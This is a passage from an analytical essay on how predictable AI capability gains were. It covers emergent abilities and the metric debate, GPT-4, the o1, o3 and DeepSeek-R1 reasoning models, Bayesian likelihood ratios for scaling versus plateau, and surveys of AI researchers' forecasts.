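Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic had described the problem a year earlier in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). Like Branwen in 2020, they noted that the average loss can fall smoothly while the score on a single task changes abruptly. They compared this to the weather, where a season's average temperature is easier to predict than a particular day's.

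The paper's examples include MMLU itself. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters all scored under 30%, little better than guessing, while the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. The paper also points out that some abilities stay unknown until a user happens to ask for them. Better curves can't predict those abilities, because nobody has a score to extrapolate.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called these jumps emergent abilities, meaning abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so that extending the small models' scores would not have predicted them. Its dozens of examples include the word-meaning test that GPT-3 had failed. Brown and colleagues had suspected that GPT-3's design was to blame, and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later did better than chance with the same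 basic design as GPT-3 and about eight times the computing power, so GPT-3's failure was not a limit of the method.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that most of the jumps come from how researchers keep score. Suppose an answer is L tokens long, and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. If the scorer accepts only a perfect answer, then

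accuracy = p^L

If the chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 70% to 90% as models grow, accuracy on a five-token answer rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. That looks like a new ability, although the average number of wrong tokens falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Multiple-choice questions have a similar effect, because the score switches from 0 to 1 when the right option becomes more probable than the others.

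Schaeffer and his co-authors tested this on arithmetic with OpenAI's models. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jumps disappeared. When they used many more test problems, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice.

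The same mathematics helps explain why OpenAI's forecasts worked. Taking the logarithm turns p^L into L × log(p), so if the loss per token follows a power law, the negative logarithm of the accuracy does too. OpenAI's formula for HumanEval has this form.

Ganguli and colleagues report that GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition was under 1% below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. If we take the first score as 1% at 6 billion, the negative logarithm of accuracy falls from 4.6 to 2.5 between 6 billion and 13 billion. Extending this trend as a power law to 175 billion gives 0.33, or an accuracy of 72%. So a forecaster who knew only the first two scores and used the right formula could have predicted most of the jump. The calculation is fragile, since it uses two points and "under 1%" could mean much less. Nobody published such a forecast at the time.

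### Objections to the metric explanation

Wei and colleagues had already thought scoring rules an incomplete explanation for the jumps, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get wrong. They confirmed that loss on several tasks improved while accuracy stayed flat, but they could not tell from this at what model size accuracy would start to rise.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) raises a sharper objection, which concerns the Brier score, one of the smooth measures that Schaeffer and his co-authors used. The score adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. On questions with four options, a model that always puts 100% on the first option has an average Brier score of 1.5, and a model that always puts 25% on each has 0.75. The second model scores much better, although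 neither model's probabilities depend on the question. A smooth improvement in the Brier score can therefore come from a model spreading its probabilities more evenly, and the ability to pick the right answer may still appear suddenly.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, also disputes that the jumps disappear when the metric changes, and gives modular arithmetic and some translation tasks as cases where they remain. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness as contested.

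Schaeffer and his co-authors seem right that many jumps were foreseeable in principle. But someone who wants a sum done needs every digit to be right, so the measure that shows a sudden jump is often the one that matters in practice. Foreseeing a jump also requires detailed results from smaller models, which OpenAI had for GPT-4 and outsiders did not.

### What later forecasting methods imply

Research since 2025 gives a better idea of how unusual OpenAI's success was. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores jumped, fell, fluctuated or showed no trend. Small changes in the set-up could also change the trend. Scores on a test of common-sense questions improved smoothly in one study but erratically in another,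 which used fewer answer choices and differed in other ways.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested how far ahead one can predict pass rates on one benchmark. The forecasts were reliable only if the largest model used to make them had at least about a hundredth of the target model's training compute. OpenAI had made its GPT-4 forecast from models with a thousandth. It may have had cleaner data, since it trained all its models the same way for this purpose, or been somewhat lucky in its choice of benchmark.

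Newer forecasting methods are more accurate because they use more information. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to continue the curve of a model's past scores. Its average error on 66 tasks is 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard formula. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that most methods require either a family of models of different sizes or scores from many different models. Outsiders in early 2023 had few comparable models and didn't know how much computing power had gone into GPT-4.

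In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of models to estimate the highest score that developers can reach with a given amount of training compute. On four of six benchmarks, including a harder version of MMLU, this limit barely moved from one group of releases to the next. On mathematics it kept rising as developers found better ways to train. This matches the forecasting record, since forecasters missed the 2022 score on MATH by a wide margin, while Steinhardt and Metaculus came close on MMLU in 2023. It is only partial support, because Zhang and colleagues tested their curves within the range of training compute they had already seen, and GPT-4 was well beyond the range of earlier models.

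Together these findings suggest that an informed reader should have been fairly confident about GPT-4's average performance, but quite unsure about any single test, and should have expected a few very large jumps among several dozen exams and benchmarks. If so, it would be a mistake to treat the results on the bar exam, the biology olympiad and the calculus exam as three separate pieces of evidence for scaling. They mostly reflect the same improvement, and OpenAI's readers noticed the exams with the largest gains.

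### The people who saw it first

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release. That summer, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates had challenged OpenAI to build a model that could pass the AP biology exam, and he expected this to take two or three years. In September he watched GPT-4 answer 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly. He later called the demonstration one of the two most impressive technology demonstrations he had ever seen.

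GPT-3.5 got a 4 in AP biology in OpenAI's own table, and 3 is usually considered a pass, so Gates's surprise looks less like a response to GPT-4 in particular. When he set the challenge, a model very much like the ones OpenAI was already selling to developers could probably have met it. Gates had unusually good access to the company, but on this question he was closer to the newcomer than to the informed reader.

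In a comment on *AI forecasting two years in*, someone who took part in both Hypermind's contest and the 2022 tournament said he had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Another commenter wished he had taken part, arguing that prediction markets are more accurate when insiders trade. A third replied that people who test a model under a confidentiality agreement have a duty not to let their bets reveal what they learned.

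These private previews make the reactions of early 2023 harder to date. An insider who became alarmed in September may have said so publicly only in March. The previews also complicate the estimate for ChatGPT. Microsoft, whose computers OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, very probably knew how good the model was when it announced its investment in January. If so, some of the evidence outsiders took from that investment was early news of GPT-4 and shouldn't be counted twice.

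### How much GPT-4 should have changed beliefs

Let E be the release of a model that scores above 80% on MMLU and improves on most other tests. Steinhardt's percentiles imply about a 60% chance of such a score by June 2023. That figure allows for the 18% chance of no new leading model. A reader in March who knew that GPT-4 was about to appear could rule that out, which raises the chance to 60/82, or 73%. An informed reader who gave E a probability of 70% to 80% was therefore in line with the best public forecasts.

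The plateau hypothesis needs splitting to give E a probability. Methods might already have been levelling off by 2022, or they might level off some years later. Suppose the informed reader thinks E has a 20% chance under an early plateau and an 80% chance under a late one, and considers the late one twice as likely. Then

P(E | plateau) = 1/3 × 20% + 2/3 × 80% = 60%

The scaling hypothesis also gives E an 80% chance, since a single model can disappoint for many reasons. This reader was at 90% on scaling after ChatGPT, so

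P(E) = 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 78%

P(scaling | E) = 0.72 / 0.78 = 92%

If GPT-4 had fallen short, the reader's confidence would have dropped to 82%. A reader who started at even odds would have given E a 70% chance and moved to 57% after seeing it. Even with quite different assumptions about the plateau, that reader could not have gone above 71% (50/70) because of the limit on expected results.

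In this calculation, GPT-4 is evidence only against an early plateau. It was equally probable under a late plateau and under scaling, so it does not favor either over the other.

Another reader thought a plateau had already begun. This reader gives scaling only 20%, and within the plateau hypothesis puts 90% on the early version. The probability of E under plateau is then 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80%, or 26%, and the likelihood ratio is 80 to 26, or 3.1. Confidence in scaling should rise from 20% to 43%. The economist Bryan Caplan, who had bet against AI doing well on his exams, was in a similar position. Such people had made a more specific prediction than the informed reader, and it failed, so a large change of mind was justified even if they had read every paper.

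The table adds OpenAI's successful predictions from small models, which make it easier for companies to justify spending on larger ones. The numbers are again illustrative.

| Observation | If scaling is right | If plateau is right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed reader: a model at least this good | 80% | 60% | 1.3 |
| Informed reader: OpenAI's predictions hold, given such a model | 90% | 80% | 1.1 |
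| Informed reader: both | 72% | 48% | 1.5 |
| Reader who expected an early plateau: a model at least this good | 80% | 26% | 3.1 |
| Newcomer: a system like GPT-4 by early 2023 | 30% | 3% | 10 |

The combined ratio of 1.5 raises the informed reader's probability from 90% to 93%. Using GPT-4's exact score of 86.4% instead of the 80% threshold would raise the ratio slightly, to perhaps 1.7, because Steinhardt's forecast gave only a 41% chance of a score that high or higher once a release was certain. Either way, GPT-4 was stronger evidence about capability for this reader than ChatGPT, and weaker evidence than GPT-3 or the results of early 2022.

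After GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, some people who followed the field expected GPT-4 in 2021. Each month without it should have slightly lowered their confidence in scaling, and part of the rise in their confidence in March 2023 only reversed that decline.

Many people thought progress was faster than it was. Someone who first encountered language models through ChatGPT saw one near the bottom of the bar exam rankings in December and another apparently near the top in March. But OpenAI had trained both models well before releasing them, and GPT-3, the last model of comparable importance in the series, was almost three years old. Anyone who concluded that such an improvement took fifteen weeks would have expected far too much from the following year.

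## o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, 2024 and 2025

In the eighteen months after GPT-4's release, no new language model improved on it as much as it had improved on GPT-3.5. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. GPT-4 scores 126 on it, and the best model released by August 2024 scores 130. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, which score 136 and 137. The record rose 7 points that day, compared with 4 points in total since GPT-4's release in March 2023.

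The public paid much more attention to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that a Chinese company released four months later. R1 scores 140, between o1-preview and the full o1 (143), which OpenAI released in December.

### How a reasoning model learns

Since 2022, people had used chain-of-thought prompting to make language models write out their steps. A reasoning model learns through reinforcement learning which steps tend to lead to right answers. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's launch post for o1, gave few details about the training but said that o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when one failed.

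DeepSeek described its own method in detail in January 2025. It starts with an ordinary pre-trained model and a problem with a known answer. The model writes a group of solutions, say 16, each with its own chain of steps. A program then gives each solution a reward, r, which is mainly 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each solution gets a score relative to its group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

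If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right solution scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, and repeats this over a great many problems.

If all 16 solutions are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need many problems that the model solves only some of the time and whose answers a program can check. Mathematics and programming have plenty of these.

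OpenAI's post included two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a 15-question exam for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States. One plotted accuracy against the computing power used for reinforcement learning, the other against test-time compute. In both charts the points lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis:

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(C)

OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes, but Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses a later version that includes them. Each chart covers about a hundredfold increase in compute. Accuracy rises from roughly 20% to 80% with test-time compute, or 30 percentage points per tenfold increase. With training compute, it rises from 33% to 66%, or about 17 points per tenfold increase. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so each line is probably the middle of an S-shaped curve.

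### Results against GPT-4o

The scores in the table come from OpenAI's post and are for a single attempt at each question, except in the programming contests, where each model could submit up to ten solutions.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| MATH | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
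| Programming contests, rank among human competitors | 11th percentile | 62nd | 89th |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

In September, customers could use only the middle model. On GPQA, o1 beat experts with doctorates whom OpenAI recruited to answer the same questions, though OpenAI warned that this did not make it more capable than a PhD in every respect. It scored 93% in physics but 65% in chemistry.

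More attempts raised the scores further. On AIME, o1 reached 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a trained scoring model chose among 1,000. A version with extra training in programming ranked in the 49th percentile at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants may submit 50 solutions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have passed the gold medal threshold.

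People who compared o1-preview's answers with GPT-4o's strongly preferred o1-preview's for data analysis, programming and mathematics. They did not prefer them for some writing tasks, so someone who used ChatGPT mainly for emails had little reason to notice a breakthrough.

### What was public before o1

Papers had already described most of the ingredients. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model with 6 billion parameters write out its reasoning on thousands of questions. They kept the reasoning that ended in a right answer, fine-tuned the model on it and repeated the process. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led there. The model scored 72.5% on a test of common sense, almost level with a fine-tuned model 30 times its size. They also showed that this process approximates reinforcement learning with a reward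 of 1 for each right answer. However, they ran it until the gains levelled off, so their results gave no reason to expect far more computing power to keep helping.

OpenAI itself published work on choosing among many solutions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label 800,000 steps in solutions written by a version of GPT-4, then trained a reward model on the labels, a method called process supervision. The reward model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct, so ten steps at 95% each give a score of 60%. Choosing among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of a sample of MATH problems. The reward model's advantage over taking the most common answer grew with the number of solutions.

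Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions, but called it "a natural next step". Lightman later worked on o1 and discusses that work in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Outsiders had also noticed the earlier paper. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a survey of ways to improve trained models, puts the gain from checking steps instead of final answers at about 8%.

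Other researchers had measured how far test-time compute can replace training. In 2021 Andy Jones trained programs of different sizes to play the board game Hex. He found that ten times as much training let a program play equally well with about a fifteenth of the test-time compute. In August 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues, at Berkeley and Google DeepMind, compared the two for language models. They found that a small model with extra test-time compute could beat a model 14 times larger on problems the small model could sometimes solve, but more pre-training worked better on the hardest problems.

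Information also leaked to Reuters, which reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had a project called Q* that could solve some primary-school mathematics problems, and that staff had warned the board about it. In July 2024 Reuters reported that the project was now called Strawberry, was meant to improve reasoning, and resembled STaR.

Just before the release, an informed reader could therefore have been about 80% sure that OpenAI would soon have a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason, and that it would be clearly better at mathematics. The size and steadiness of the gain were much harder to foresee. No public work had shown a language model improving so regularly over a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's training chart was probably the most informative part of the release, and a reader who only tried o1-preview would have missed it.

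### The slowdown reports of November 2024

Two months after o1-preview, several news outlets reported that pre-training was giving smaller gains than before. Understanding AI's *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?* collects the reports. According to The Information, OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that a new version of Gemini was falling short of Google's expectations and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was behind schedule. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the best-known believers in scaling, told Reuters that "the 2010s were the age of scaling" and that researchers were now looking for discoveries again.

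These accounts were mostly anonymous and described unfinished models, but they were significant because they reported similar trouble at three rival companies. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It scores 138 on Epoch's index, about 8 points above GPT-4o and higher than any earlier model without reasoning training, but 5 points below o1. So bigger pre-training runs still helped, but they were no longer the best use of additional money.

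GPT-4 had been equally probable under the scaling hypothesis and under a late plateau, but the November reports were the kind of news to expect from a late plateau. That is why a second way to turn computing power into ability mattered so much. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that the gains from pre-training will run out too early. If the reader knows of no other way to scale, the chance of a plateau is also 60%. If a second way has the same chance of running out too early, independently of the first, the chance of a plateau falls to 36%, because both would have to run out.

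The two ways are not really independent, because reinforcement learning starts from a pre-trained model and can't teach it anything from problems it never solves. If the second way fails 80% of the time when the first does, the chance of a plateau is 48%, still well below 60%.

### o3 and its corrections

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, three months after o1-preview. Its two most striking results were on tests where earlier models had done very badly.

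ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People find most of them easy. GPT-3 scored 0% and GPT-4o 5%, and ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, described o1's scores as modest. o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. François Chollet, who created the test, called this a "genuine breakthrough" in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) and wrote that everyone's intuitions about AI would need updating.

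Using 172 times as much computing power added only 12 points to o3's score. That is roughly 5 points per tenfold increase (172 is about 10^2.2), compared with 30 on OpenAI's AIME chart. The gain was smaller partly because o3 was already near the top of the scale, and the extra computing power did halve its mistakes.

The o3 result also cost far more than people first thought. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded a price of $6,677 for the cheaper run on 400 public puzzles, which ARC Prize has since revised to $66,772. At the revised prices, the expensive run on 100 non-public puzzles cost about $4,560 per puzzle, while ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 for each. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on most of the test's public training puzzles. ARC-AGI was becoming easier for everyone, since by then a combination of low-cost programs from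 a public contest could reach 81% on another private set.

The o3 released to customers in April 2025 was a different model that used less computing power. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low setting and 53% at medium. It scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the test.

FrontierMath, the other test, consists of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI had collected from over 60 mathematicians. OpenAI reported that o3 solved 25.2%, where earlier models had managed about 2%. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's funding of the benchmark became public the same day. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI owned the problems and had the solutions, except those to a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. In April, Epoch tested the released o3,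 which scored about 10% (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*). An article on Business Ghana gives possible reasons for the lower score, including a different selection of problems and the released model's smaller computing budget.

OpenAI's access to the solutions is a good reason to trust the 25.2% score less, although nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on them. The ARC-AGI result is better evidence because ARC Prize ran the test on puzzles that weren't public. The later corrections matter more for judging what customers could do with o3 in 2025 than for judging what its methods could achieve.

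Chollet did not regard o3 as evidence for scaling, writing that "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results". He concluded that further progress depended on new ideas. Someone who thinks the scaling hypothesis is only about pre-training should agree, and count o1 and o3 as evidence for a different method. But OpenAI had already combined pre-training with reinforcement learning in InstructGPT, so it seems fairer to treat the reasoning models as existing methods used on a much larger scale.

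### Diminishing returns and checkable answers

A straight line on a logarithmic compute axis means that each equal gain takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, discussed o1's charts this way in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). When a method needs exponentially more resources for linear gains, computer scientists usually take that as a sign that it is failing. Ord described the scaling laws as proof of "poor but predictable scaling", which had worked because companies had so much room to spend more.

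In his later paper, Ord pointed out that the line for reinforcement learning is half as steep as the line for test-time compute. An equal gain therefore takes twice as many factors of ten, so matching the gain from 100 times as much test-time compute takes 10,000 times as much training compute. OpenAI's training curve for o3 fits this. Accuracy on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as training compute increased 10,000-fold.

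The first increases added little to the total cost of training because reinforcement learning started out so small. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by (1 + 10)/2, or 5.5. In November 2025 he thought the leading companies were close to that point. He estimated that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. This very rough estimate assumes that 1,000 times as much test-time compute replaces 100 times as much training. Jones's rate for Hex gives 225 instead of 100, which lowers the million to about 50,000, but no company could afford either increase.

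That leaves test-time compute, which the developer has to pay for with every question. Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that most of the benefit of reasoning training comes from letting models make good use of much longer chains of thought. In one comparison of two Anthropic models, one model's chains were about 30 times as long as the other's.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord estimated his slopes from a handful of points, and that better training algorithms can more than double such a slope. The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability also falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. Solving about 27% of FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December, and the price fell threefold. But Epoch AI had reached one conclusion similar to Ord's, that if reasoning training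 kept growing tenfold every few months, it would hit the limit on total computing power within perhaps a year and then grow only about fourfold a year.

Ord expected perhaps another jump or two from reinforcement learning before the easy gains ended. Progress on Epoch's index has not slowed since he wrote, with the best score rising from 153 to 162 by June 2026, or about 17 points a year. This counts against using the o1 charts to predict an early stop, but it doesn't refute his arithmetic, because the gains may have come from better data and algorithms.

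Diminishing returns also do little to distinguish the two hypotheses. The scaling law of 2020 already required a million times the computing power to halve the loss, as informed readers knew. The dependence on checkable answers is a more serious limitation, because a program can mark a sum but not a business plan or a difficult conversation with a client. As with Minerva, success at mathematics need not lead to broad usefulness, and the preference tests for o1-preview are consistent with this. The skill showed some sign of carrying over, as in the science questions, but those had definite answers too.

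### DeepSeek-R1 and Nvidia

DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, had published nearly everything important about its models before the stock market reacted.

| Date | What became public |
|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | A free preview of a DeepSeek reasoning model, with its chain of thought visible |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, with a report on its design and a cost of $5.6 million for the final training run |
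| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, with its training method, its weights and AIME scores level with o1's |
| 27 January 2025 | DeepSeek's app leads Apple's US download chart, and Nvidia's shares fall 17% |

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost almost $600 billion in market value that Monday, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. Commentators attributed the fall to the news that DeepSeek had matched OpenAI for under $6 million. DeepSeek had published that figure a month earlier for V3, the ordinary language model from which it made R1. It calculated the figure by multiplying 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and stated in its report that this left out earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's reinforcement learning at about $294,000.

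V3 took little computing power to train, but not much less than expected from the trend. It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the 6 × N × D rule, training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, about a sixth of the 2 × 10²⁵ that Forethought gives for GPT-4. Forethought also cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result threefold each year, which is a factor of about seven over the 21 months between the two releases. V3 was probably somewhat ahead of that trend, because it is also the better model, scoring 133 on Epoch's index against GPT-4's 126.

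R1 did contain new information for an informed reader. DeepSeek showed that rewarding correct final answers was enough to produce long, self-correcting chains of thought. An experimental version, R1-Zero, was trained without human examples of such reasoning, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. DeepSeek had also tried scoring individual steps and searching through a tree of possible steps, and reported that neither worked well enough to keep. These results made STaR look like a closer precursor to the reasoning models than *Let's Verify Step by Step*. DeepSeek had caught up with o1-preview in four months despite restricted access to the best chips, so OpenAI's method could not have been very hard to copy. Anyone could download R1, and DeepSeek charged about 4% as much for its output as OpenAI charged for o1's.

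o1 could already do these things, and the low cost was also known by 27 January. Investors had had four trading days to respond to R1 and a month to respond to V3. The biggest change over the weekend was that millions of Americans heard about DeepSeek and downloaded its app, which was free and showed its reasoning as it worked. The case resembles EntreMed's in 1998, when the company's share price moved after old results appeared on a front page. Nvidia's shares regained about 9% on 28 January.

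Salience may explain only part of the fall. Technical papers take time to digest, and the app's popularity was evidence of adoption, which mattered because a free rival could reduce what OpenAI and others earned and therefore what they spent on chips. But this justified at most a modest change in beliefs about chip demand, and the direction of that change was debatable, because cheaper models can also lead people to use more computing power. Reasoning models already used more of it on each question.

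### Whether progress sped up

Measurements since 2025 mostly show faster progress after the first reasoning models. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index rose by 14 points a year once they appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), also from Epoch AI, tests how well eight kinds of curve, fitted to four measures of ability, predicted later results. On three of these measures (the index, a combined mathematics score and the length of task AI can complete), the best description was one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and was two to three times as steep.

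The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In this test, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of work, and notes that the three measures that sped up focus heavily on mathematics and programming. This supports the objection about checkable answers, though WeirdML has only about a year of results from before o1.

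METR, a research group that tests AI agents, measures task length by a model's time horizon, which is how many hours a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In an update with more tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Doubling every seven months multiplies the time horizon by about 3.3 in a year, and doubling every 89 days multiplies it by 17.

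The faster figures depend a good deal on the choice of tasks. METR's older task set gave 165 and 109 days for the same periods. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The timing also makes it hard to credit o1 with all of this. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the index's acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and METR's to October. With so few leading models, either date could be off by months. Developers were also changing several things at once, and some may have used more reinforcement learning before anyone sold a reasoning model. By 2026, AI was helping with the research itself, which is another possible cause. Globaia summarises a METR estimate from that November that progress at Anthropic had about doubled.

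### Likelihood ratios for the reasoning models

The likelihood ratios can't include these later measurements. The informed reader in this table has read the papers on STaR and process supervision and has seen the press reports about Strawberry. The probabilities in each row are illustrative and conditional on the earlier rows.

| Observation | If scaling is right | If plateau is right | Likelihood ratio |
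|---|---|---|---|
| Informed reader: a reasoning model clearly better at mathematics by the end of 2024 | 85% | 75% | 1.1 |
| Informed reader: gains this large, and steady in both charts | 50% | 28% | 1.8 |
| Informed reader: reports that pre-training is slowing | 45% | 65% | 0.7 |
| Informed reader: o3's results three months after o1-preview | 45% | 30% | 1.5 |
| Informed reader: an open model matches o1 by January 2025 | 70% | 60% | 1.2 |
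| Informed reader: all five | 6.0% | 2.5% | 2.5 |
| Newcomer: systems like these by early 2025 | 30% | 2.5% | 12 |

The first two rows give o1 a ratio of 2, the same as GPT-3 and more than GPT-4's 1.5. A reader who was at 93% after GPT-4 would have risen to 96% with o1, fallen to 95% after the slowdown reports and reached 97% by the end of January. These steps are small only because the reader was already confident. Someone at 50% in August 2024, perhaps because GPT-4 had gone so long without a successor, would have moved to 67%, then 58%, then 68% and then 71%.

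The second row is the most open to dispute. A reader who thinks reinforcement learning will never work well without checkable answers could reasonably put the plateau figure at 40%, which would lower that row's ratio to 1.25 and o1's combined ratio to 1.4.

o1 carried about 1.0 bits of evidence for the informed reader, compared with 0.14 for ChatGPT's abilities and roughly 0.2 for R1. The order was almost reversed for public attention. o1 made the technology news, but it didn't bring a rush of new users, as ChatGPT had, or a crash in chip shares, as R1 later did. At first OpenAI offered o1-preview only to paying subscribers, who could send it 30 messages a week, and hid the model's full reasoning from them. Most people who used free chatbots had therefore never watched a reasoning model work until they opened DeepSeek's app. R1 gave them much of the evidence that informed readers had received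 from o1 in September, so a large change of mind in January was partly justified for them, as it had been for newcomers to ChatGPT.

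## How far beliefs moved: surveys, forecasts and markets

The likelihood ratios given so far estimate how far each release should have changed beliefs. Surveys of AI researchers, Metaculus forecasts, opinion polls and bond prices give some idea of how far beliefs actually changed. None was designed to measure the effect of a single release, and each covers different people and a different question.

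### AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 answers of 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI venues.

Survey respondents answered one of two questions about human-level AI. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, even if no one adopted it.

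| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 50% chance by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every task, 10% chance by | – | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The figure of 2138 comes from Alexander. GPT-3, Chinchilla and PaLM all came out in the six years before the 2022 survey. Over those years, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved by one year, and the date for every occupation moved 26 years later. Then, in little more than a year, the task date moved 13 years earlier and the occupation date 48 years earlier.

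The 13-year shift is a modest change when expressed as odds. A smooth curve through the 10% and 50% dates from 2022 gives roughly a 36% chance of machines doing every task by 2047. In 2023 that chance was 50%, so the odds rose by a factor of about 1.8. The ratios estimated earlier for ChatGPT and GPT-4 multiply to about 2.5 for an informed reader, counting adoption, and a newcomer's ratio for ChatGPT alone was 12. The comparison is rough, because doing every task is a much higher bar than the broad ability in the scaling hypothesis. Still, the researchers' change of view was not obviously too large for informed readers, and it was small for newcomers.

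The dates depend heavily on how Grace and colleagues asked the question. They gave half the respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked for years, and gave the other half three future dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and asked for probabilities. For every task, the answers of people asked for years reached a 50% chance after 17 years, and those of people asked for probabilities reached it after 34. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, so 2047 is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%, not the answer of a typical respondent.

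The gap between the dates forecast for tasks and occupations is even larger, at about 70 years, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason. People answered the occupation question after estimating dates for particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, which may have made them think harder about the obstacles. They may also have pictured robots when thinking about jobs but not when thinking about tasks.

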